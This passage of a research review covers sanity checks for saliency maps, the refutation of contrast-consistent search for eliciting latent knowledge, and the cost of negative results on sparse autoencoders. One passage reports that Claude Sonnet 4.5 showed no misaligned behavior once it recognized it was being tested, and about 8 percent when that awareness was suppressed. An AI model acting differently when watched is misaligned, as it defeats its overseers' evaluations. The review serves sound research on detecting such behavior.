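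Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had biased the tests. If an image contains one centered object, a random network's map and a correct map for the trained network may both highlight it. They built tasks in which these maps should differ. In one, each image paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's Guided Backprop map highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both objects. Guided Backprop can therefore reflect what a network has learned. But on ordinary images a user still can't tell whether it does, which was the practical problem.

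The most serious technical criticism came from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. One common measure of how alike two maps A and B are, the structural similarity index, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method outputs pure noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, so the maps look very different and the method passes easily. Plain gradients are noisy, which may have helped them pass.

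Binder and colleagues also pointed out that randomizing only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers ignore a patch of lake, the patch should stay dark in the map whatever happens above, so even a good method's map may change only a little. In a different kind of test, they blurred parts of the image and checked whether each map had identified the parts that affected the prediction. Guided Backprop did much better than plain gradients.

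Several of these critics had helped develop a rival method that also scores poorly on the weight test, so they had a reason to look for faults in the test. Their objection about the lower layers shows that the test should not be used to rank methods, but it does not explain why Guided Backprop maps stay the same when the whole network is random. Researchers have since tried to repair the test. In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström and colleagues (2023) proposed one version that averages out noise and another that measures how much more complex a map becomes after full randomization.

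### What users of saliency maps did next

Users only partly changed their practice. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) still explained a network's decisions with a variant of Guided Backprop, five years after the method failed. But the weight test has become a common check. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method, includes the test but omits the structural similarity index because of the problems Binder and colleagues found. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes both of the 2018 tests in a reporting checklist and describes them as necessary but not sufficient.

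Applied researchers use the weight test too. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, SmoothGrad maps kept a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the originals after the network's top layers were randomized, compared with about 0.4 for Grad-CAM. *FedXCrop* warns readers to keep this in mind when interpreting SmoothGrad's good scores for locating diseased spots. Results also vary with the task, as Yona and Greenfeld would expect. In *GNN-VIEW* (2026), Integrated Gradients did fairly well on a weather model, despite its poor reputation on this test.

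Researchers also applied the idea to other methods. Heap and colleagues cited the 2018 paper when they tested SAEs on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes random networks as a control for interpretability methods in general. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. For linear probes, the random-network control removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

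### A training objective for truth

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) addresses a problem that matters more directly for AI safety. A language model may write something false even though its activations contain the right answer, for example by imitating a common human mistake. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS to recover the answer from the activations without telling the probe which answers were right. Ordinary linear probes need these labels, which people can't supply for questions that only the model can answer.

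CCS turns each yes-no question into a pair of statements. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". The method records the model's activations for each text and subtracts the average of each group, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then assigns a probability of being true to each version, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes the average of

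L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small if at least one probability is close to zero, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and the contradictory pair 0.9 and 0.8 gives 1.13.

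Across five language models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2 percent accurate, the models' own answers were 67.2 percent accurate, and a probe trained with labels was 83.7 percent accurate. When Burns and colleagues showed one model a series of wrong answers first, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the accuracy of CCS did not fall. They argued that the method works because few other features in a model are as logically consistent as truth.

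### The proof that any feature will do

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that this argument fails. Take any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an odd number of letters, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. Now suppose a probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The loss is

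L = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

A probe that detects only whether a question has an odd number of letters meets the consistency condition as well as any probe can. That condition was supposed to identify truth, but every property of the question satisfies it.

A second theorem covers probes that are not perfectly confident. Any trained probe can be changed to give any other set of answers by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on each question where it disagrees with those answers. Its loss stays the same. The proof uses a slightly corrected loss because the original favors low probabilities. A probe that had to give every text the same probability would minimize the original loss at 0.4 instead of 0.5.

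The theorems don't show that a linear probe can represent every such property, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. In one, they asked about the sentiment of movie reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. They trained CCS 50 times from different random starts, and many of the resulting probes perfectly separated "Banana" from "Shed". Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 percent, or chance.

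A more realistic version added to each review the opinion of a character called Alice, who thought it was positive or negative. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, Alice disliked capitalism and gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. Nearly half of the CCS probes matched Alice's answers on texts about companies while answering well on other topics.

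The effect was weaker in a model further trained to follow instructions, where Alice had to repeat her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledged that a probe could predict Alice's opinion by checking whether two words in the prompt matched, without representing anyone's beliefs. Either way, the probe had not found what the model knew. Changes that a user might innocently make to the prompt also had an effect. On questions about common misconceptions, accuracy depended on whether the prompt included an instruction to interpret the questions literally.

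Burns had suggested an answer to this kind of objection in 2022. If only a few features in a model behave like truth, researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that the list would be short, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text.

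### How many groups worked on CCS

The method never attracted many researchers. Farquhar and colleagues cite five earlier critiques by others. Huben suggested in December 2022, the month the method appeared, that a model could contain many truth-like features. In March 2023 Roger built several different probes with low loss and high accuracy. Emmons pointed out in May that a standard statistical method, which ignores consistency, was 97 to 98 percent as effective. Levinstein and Herrmann argued in July that consistency alone can't identify truth, and in November Fry and colleagues questioned whether the probe's outputs were probabilities.

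*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) addressed the same broader problem. Its group and the original CCS team bring the total to about seven groups. Others may have tried CCS without publishing, so ten is a reasonable guess. If each spent the equivalent of three months on it, the total was about 2.5 group-years, compared with 10 to 20 group-years per year for SAEs. Much of the published follow-up tested the method rather than extending it, so this small field had a high q in the waiting-time model.

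The final refutation therefore came from more than one skeptic. Earlier critics had raised most of the doubts, and Farquhar and colleagues added a general proof and controlled experiments. The proof is only a few lines of algebra, so a reader could have found it in the week the method came out.

Few researchers used the method, so few had to change course. At least five other papers in 2023 already used labels to train probes for truth, and later work on detecting deception, including the Apollo Research study that compared probes with SAEs, also used linear probes. Interest in the method's goal continued. In a talk posted in 2024, Varma still argued that developers need ways to check a model's account of how it achieves its performance.

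### What the two refutations took

| | Saliency maps | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|
| Method proposed | December 2014 (Guided Backprop) | December 2022 |
| First published warning | 2016 | December 2022 |
| Refutation | October 2018 | December 2023 |
| Lag from proposal to refutation | 46 months | 12 months |
| Authors of the refutation | 6 | 6 |
| Labor, at six months per author | 0.6 group-years | 0.6 group-years |

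If the proof by Nie and colleagues counts as the refutation of Guided Backprop, the lag is 41 months, and their team of three adds at most 0.3 group-years.

Neither refutation required training a large model. Adebayo and colleagues took an existing Inception v3 and randomized its weights, and most of the networks they trained themselves were small ones that recognize digits and clothing. Farquhar and colleagues ran existing language models to collect activations, then trained linear probes on them. One of these models, Chinchilla, was available only inside Google, but the team got similar results in many of the same tests on T5, a public model with 11 billion parameters.

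Both teams depended on other people's work. Adebayo and colleagues used another Google team's open-source versions of the saliency methods, and a reply from Sundararajan and Taly helped them correct an overly broad claim. Farquhar and colleagues reused three of the original datasets and built on earlier critiques. They also discussed their work with several of those critics and with Burns, who commented on drafts.

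## Could a small skeptical team have found the same limits for less?

A team of six discredited some kinds of saliency map, and another team of six refuted contrast-consistent search. Whether a team of that size could have done the same for SAEs depends on when each test became possible, how much work it took, and whether other researchers would have believed the result.

### When each test became possible

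| Flaw | Lag | Authors | Computing | Shared tools | Earliest feasible date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | None (4 months to an explanation) | 3 for the explanation | About 12 hours on one graphics card per SAE | An outside replication | October 2023 |
| Feature absorption | 11 months | 6 | One graphics card, 500 million tokens per SAE | Gemma Scope, SAELens, Neuronpedia | December 2022 on artificial data, late 2023 on a small language model |
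| Random networks score like trained ones | 15 months | 4 | Over 100 SAEs, most on 100 million tokens | EleutherAI's training and scoring code | October 2023 |
| Frozen dictionaries score nearly as well | 28 months | 6 | About 480 hours on one high-end card | A public language model | October 2023 |
| Simple methods match or beat SAEs | 12 to 17 months | 3 to 8 per study | Small, apart from the training of Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope | October 2023 on a small model, May 2024 for steering a large one |

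The last column gives the earliest date a competent team could have run some version of the test. Outsiders no longer had to write their own training code after 23 October 2023, the date LessWrong gives for Nanda's replication.

An early test might not have convinced anyone, though. The public SAEs of late 2023 were for very small language models. If their latents had failed to detect harmful requests, the obvious explanation would have been that such a small model can't recognize harm. A convincing comparison with probes needed a capable model and good SAEs for it, which most outsiders lacked until Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in August 2024. That wait accounts for ten of the 12 to 17 months of lag on practical tasks.

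The frozen-dictionary test did not have to wait for anything, yet nobody published it for 28 months.

### The cost of a team and the cost of the surge

A fair comparison uses March 2025, when Google DeepMind stepped back from SAE research, as the end date for both the small team and the wider field. By then, researchers had published at least one clear report of each of the four kinds of flaw.

The team would first have to do the work behind those reports. By the earlier estimates, the explanation of dead latents and the absorption paper took about 0.2 group-years each. The two January 2025 papers, on random networks and on different seeds, had six authors between them, which comes to 0.6 group-years if each author worked for six months. The four studies of practical tasks took 0.9 group-years counting only the people who carried them out, or 2.4 counting every coauthor. The total is therefore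 1.9 or 3.4 group-years.

A team without hindsight would also have run tests that led nowhere, and it might have had to build its own SAEs. How much each would have added to the total is a guess, so the table shows several values for both.

| Group-years, except for the multiplier | Cheap | Middle | Expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that found a flaw | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Multiplier for tests that led nowhere | 1 | 2 | 3 |
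| Learning the method | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Building SAEs and tools | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | about 2.2 | about 4.6 | about 11.5 |

The figures for the surge are just as rough. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), which was based on about an hour's work per research agenda, estimated that 10 to 50 full-time equivalents worked on SAEs and related methods. With five people to a group, that is 2 to 10 group-years per year. The range is plausible, since Anthropic had estimated in April that all of mechanistic interpretability had about 50 full-time positions. The 2025 edition's estimate of 50 to 100 people gives 10 to 20 group-years per year. The lower rate from October 2023 to the end of 2024, plus the higher rate for the first three months of 2025, gives a total of 5 to 17.5 group-years, with a midpoint of about 11.

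Under the middle assumptions, the team would have needed about two-fifths as much labor as the surge. Under the high-labor assumptions, it would have needed as much as the midpoint estimate for the surge and more than twice the lowest estimate. The multiplier matters most, and there is little evidence about it because researchers seldom publish tests that found nothing wrong.

This comparison counts all of the surge's work as effort spent on the negative results. If a share v of that work was worth doing anyway, the surge's net effort is 11(1 − v), which drops below 4.6 once v passes about 0.6. Gemma Scope and the Matryoshka design remained useful, but many improvements in reconstruction probably did not, since they hardly helped with probing. Nobody has added up the two kinds of work, so it is unclear whether the team would have needed less effort by this measure.

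The team would also have been slow. Under the middle assumptions, five people who started in October 2023 would have finished in 2028. Four such teams could have finished in February 2025, but they would have used about 5.3 group-years in total, because each team has to learn the method. Under the low-effort assumptions, a single team that began with absorption could have reported it by March 2024, six months before anyone did, but would have needed until late 2025 to finish the rest. Matching the surge's speed would therefore have taken about 20 full-time skeptics, still far fewer people than worked on SAEs by 2025.

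Computing costs hardly change the comparison unless the team had to replace Gemma Scope. At an assumed $3 an hour, the 480 hours of training for the frozen-dictionary study would cost $1,440, much less than a month of one researcher's salary.

### What Google DeepMind regretted

Some of the best evidence that a small team could have found the same limits for less comes from Google DeepMind, one of the main contributors to the surge. In December 2025, its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concluded that the interpretability team had made "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 SAE work and had progressed much more slowly than it could have, because it had judged SAEs by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity instead of by what they could do.

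The team had taken up SAEs hoping they would make any activation interpretable. In the first six months after Anthropic's October 2023 paper, it learned little about whether they could. It learned that the method still worked on very large models, and it found designs with lower reconstruction error. But it could not tell what a lower error meant when the error was still far from zero, or how low the error had to be for a given use.

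In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after that essay appeared, Nanda also recalled learning little in the first half of 2024. The team made progress when it stopped asking whether it was on course for a complete decomposition of the model and started asking what it could do with the technique.

By this account, the team's choice of measure held it back, rather than a shortage of people. That supports the case for a small skeptical team, whose whole job would have been to choose better measures. It is weaker evidence that outsiders would have chosen well, since experienced researchers with ample resources took about a year to do so. Those researchers doubt they could have reached their conclusion with any confidence without testing SAEs on tasks.

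The essay also shows how little work a strong baseline can take. When Anthropic ran its usual misbehavior tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0 percent because the model had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. The best direction came from a single pair of prompts, one about being in a test and the other about talking to a real user. SAEs did not produce a better one, although many groups had worked on them partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

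Google DeepMind now advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, set a time limit on open-ended exploration, and then look for a task that can confirm what they found. The team aims for two weeks but expects the right limit to differ between researchers.

### The skeptics of 2024

Others had made similar complaints much earlier. On 5 May 2024, about two weeks before Anthropic published its paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper listed ten things the paper might do. He gave probabilities of 80 to 99 percent to three demonstrations, such as showing that people find the latents meaningful. He gave 5 to 25 percent to the other seven, which were harder, such as finding and removing a harmful behavior as effectively as other methods.

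Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, judged that the paper had done the first three and none of the other seven. The probabilities add up to 3.74 expected successes, so the paper fell 0.74 short of even this modest expectation. Casper objected that Anthropic kept presenting selected examples instead of comparing SAEs with other methods on practical tasks. Researchers outside mechanistic interpretability had been asking for such comparisons since at least 2016. Casper did not consider SAE research itself misguided.

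The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* was about whether researchers would achieve eight of the ten within another year, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved to "no" in June 2025. This is weak confirmation, because the market was small and its creator presumed the answer after inviting objections. More importantly, Casper had mostly predicted which experiments Anthropic would report, and correctly predicting that nobody will run a test doesn't show that the method fails it.

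Two checks by another critic, whose own team had trained SAEs in autumn 2023, came closer to negative results. In June 2024, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (Aizi, 2024) suggested searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and checking how often the Golden Gate Bridge latent failed to activate on it. This tests for the kind of gap that absorption produces, and Aizi proposed it three months before Chanin and colleagues described absorption.

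Aizi also took 22 safety-related latents from Anthropic's smallest SAE and looked for counterparts in its largest. Only seven, or 32 percent, had one. Seven months later, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different random starts shared about 30 percent of their latents. The two percentages are close partly by luck, because Aizi matched published descriptions by eye and compared SAEs of different sizes. Even so, one reader had found a sign of the problem using only Anthropic's paper and its published examples.

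"Scaling Monosemanticity" also contained evidence that SAEs can miss some of what a model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Anthropic found latents for only about 60 percent of them in its largest SAE.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, made a more precise forecast in 2024, in response to a research agenda built on SAEs. Greenblatt would bet that mild changes to SAEs would not let researchers replace parts of a model with short explanations people can understand and still match the performance of a model trained with at least 75 percent of the original computing. Greenblatt gave this ambitious kind of interpretability about a 5 percent chance of fully succeeding before AI greatly speeds up research, but still called it a decent bet. Greenblatt was more worried that many people thought the field was further along than it was.

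The agenda's author was also unsure that SAEs were the final answer, but defended using the best available method while looking for a better one. Nobody seems to have run the test that would settle the bet, but the evidence since then favors Greenblatt. In December 2025, Google DeepMind still considered near-complete reverse engineering far out of reach and saw no sign that SAEs' approximation error would go away.

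Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had the broadest doubts. Commenting on Google DeepMind's change of course, he called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of genius worship, particularly around Chris Olah of Anthropic. He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in machine learning safety, so his criticism was not only hindsight. But his doubts about the whole field were too general to show what was wrong with SAEs or which test to run, and he would have looked equally right if SAEs had failed for any other reason.

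Another commenter argued, more usefully, that older work on explaining models had already run into the same problems and that mechanistic interpretability researchers had mostly ignored it. For example, the random-weights test for saliency maps was six years old when Heap and colleagues ran a similar test on SAEs.

### Why the warnings changed little

SAE research kept growing despite the skeptics. In *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed*, a 2024 collection of practitioners' views, Nanda called SAEs "a really big deal" in mechanistic interpretability. The estimated number of people working on them was higher the following year.

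This is partly because a forecast gives believers little to check. Some readers of *EIS XIII* also thought Anthropic had chosen its experiments sensibly. One pointed out that independent researchers could test how robust the latents were, but only a company like Anthropic could find out whether SAEs worked on a large model. Another defended hype as a good way to attract the criticism that exposes flaws.

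An actual negative result from a lone team might not have achieved much more. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that SAEs are a major advance. A major advance might still fail a particular test 70 percent of the time, because the task is a poor fit or the SAE is badly trained, while a mediocre method would fail it 95 percent of the time. One failure then lowers the researcher's confidence from 50 to 42 percent, and four independent failures lower it to 23 percent. These numbers are invented, but the small drop after one failure is consistent with Google DeepMind's decision not to change course on its own result alone.

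Smith and colleagues explained that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental fault in SAEs from one that better training would fix. They retrained their SAEs on chat data partly to make sure the comparison was fair. A skeptical team could have taken the same precaution, but critics could always have asked for another.

Who reports a failure also matters. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that the team behind the 113-dataset study "really wanted SAEs to win" and was at first fooled by promising results. Readers have less reason to suspect such a team of giving SAEs too little care than they would if the team's job were to find fault. But a single group of disappointed users would have the same advantage, so it doesn't require a crowd.

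The crowd's other main contribution was public tools. A company would have had less reason to release Gemma Scope if hardly anyone had wanted to use SAEs. Tests also became shared tools. Farrell and colleagues' unlearning experiment became part of SAEBench, so later groups could use it to check whether new SAEs did better. But a single laboratory built Gemma Scope, and a funder could have paid for a similar release, or for a few good SAEs, without waiting for dozens of groups to take up the method.

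### How independent the groups were

If a crowd helps mainly by producing several separate failures, the number of separate sources matters more than the number of papers. Apart from dead latents, the negative results up to March 2025 came mainly from seven studies: two on probing and one each on absorption, unlearning, steering, random networks and different seeds.

Many of the researchers knew one another's work firsthand, and shared authors connect four of the seven studies. *SAEBench* has 15 authors, including two of the six from the absorption paper, all three from the unlearning paper and three of the eight from Google DeepMind's probing study. One of them, Nanda, also coauthored the other probing study, by Kantamneni and colleagues. The remaining three studies, on steering, random networks and different seeds, share no authors with these four or with each other, so the seven studies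 came from four separate groups.

This count is slightly too strict, because SAEBench appeared in December 2024, after the papers on absorption and unlearning. Joint work on it can't have shaped those two results, though it may have shaped later research. The authors also didn't all agree. Marks, for example, later disputed what the probing studies had shown.

Training programs added more links. Two of the practical studies began at MATS, which reports that a scholar from its summer 2024 program co-founded Decode Research, an organization that builds tools. Joseph Bloom of Decode Research supervised the absorption project.

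Shared tools were probably a greater threat to independence than shared authors. Five of the seven studies used Gemma Scope, so a hidden fault in those SAEs could have caused several failures at once. In the example with invented numbers, four failures from one faulty set of SAEs would be little more evidence than one failure. However, Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they had trained themselves, and Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments with another group's SAEs. The studies of random networks and different seeds did not depend on Gemma Scope.

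The skeptics were not fully independent either. Casper thanked Greenblatt and Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris for useful points in an online discussion, though they had not advised on the essay.

The surge of perhaps 10 to 20 groups produced about four separate lines of criticism. Three or four small teams could have produced as many, as long as they used different SAEs and did not all learn the method from the same people.

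### Popularity as evidence

A crowd can also delay criticism by making a method look sound. In early 2025, when the random-network result was new, a forum reader asked how seriously to take it. The reader estimated that SAEs made up half of all mechanistic interpretability research and thought it unlikely that so many talented people were mistaken.

This would be a good argument if those people had each tested SAEs and reached their own conclusions. If 11 people each have a 60 percent chance of judging a method correctly, and judge independently, their majority will be right about 75 percent of the time. If ten of them copy the eleventh, the majority will be right 60 percent of the time, the same as one person. Many researchers came to SAEs through a mentor, a program or a famous paper, so their judgments were probably closer to copied than independent.

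The lack of published failures was similarly misleading. It was poor evidence that sparse autoencoders worked, because in February 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only a few practical successes too, each a single detailed example.

Casper worried that Anthropic's publicity had helped convince some people outside the field that interpretability was solved, or soon would be. Commenters traced one such claim to letters from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to the UK Parliament and President Biden. Most commenters blamed the firm, since Anthropic's researchers had been open about how much remained to be done. Two people connected with the letters later admitted that the claim was false.

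The same shortcut can mislead people once a method becomes unpopular. agarriga has met researchers who now say that SAEs don't work and considers this an overcorrection, even though SAEs haven't helped in agarriga's own research. One team's decision to leave a field is better evidence than a forecast, but if others leave only because that team did, their departures add little evidence.

### Where the effort went after March 2025

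Google DeepMind's interpretability team did shift its focus. Smith and colleagues planned to study how further training changes a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. By December 2025 the team had dropped complete reverse engineering as its main goal and was choosing problems by their importance for safety. It still used SAEs to explore unexplained behavior. That month Google DeepMind also released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for its newer Gemma 3 models, so it was still making SAE research cheaper for other researchers.

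Other critics and early contributors also changed methods. Lee Sharkey, who led the first report on SAEs in 2022, turned with colleagues to breaking down a model's weights instead of its activations, though for theoretical reasons rather than because of the probing results. Aryaman Arora and Zhengxuan Wu, who had led the *AxBench* comparison of steering methods, went back to individual neurons. In a 2026 paper with two colleagues, they reported that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behavior on a standard grammar test.

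The field as a whole did not shrink. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), published at the end of the year, estimated that 50 to 100 full-time equivalents were working on SAEs and related methods, up from 10 to 50 the year before. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the apparent growth may partly reflect a more thorough search. Even so, a large exodus seems unlikely given these estimates.

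Lamsiyah and colleagues sorted the studies in their survey by main topic, which gives some idea of what people were working on:

| Main topic | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of dictionaries | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Methods for studying latents | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Circuits and reasoning | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety and alignment | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 1 | 5 | 6 |
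| Linguistic structure and text analysis | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Speech and multimodal models | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 18 | 53 | 66 |

The share of studies mainly about designing dictionaries fell from 28 percent in 2024 to 23 percent in 2025 and 15 percent in 2026. Google DeepMind had asked for a shift in this direction, with less work on reconstruction and sparsity. However, ten of the 13 additional studies in 2026 were about speech and multimodal models, so much of the growth came from applying SAEs to new kinds of data.

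The survey dates preprints by their final versions, so these counts lag behind events. Some of the work listed for 2026 began before Google DeepMind's announcement, and a decline could take another year to appear.

Negative results continued at the 2026 conferences. Korznikov and colleagues presented their frozen dictionaries at ICML, 16 months after the announcement. CLaS-Bench, a new benchmark presented at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, compared ways of making a model answer in a chosen language. Difference in means scored 84.5 when applied directly to the activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not be the only cause of the gap. Still, the gap resembles what *AxBench* found a year and a half earlier.

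Advice to newcomers has changed more clearly than the number of papers. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg, who had no part in the earlier studies, recommend using a well-tuned probe to detect a known concept and trying directions in the activations to control a model's output before turning to an SAE. They find SAEs most attractive for discovery and for comparisons across many questions. Google DeepMind had reached much the same view by December 2025, ten months before the survey appeared.
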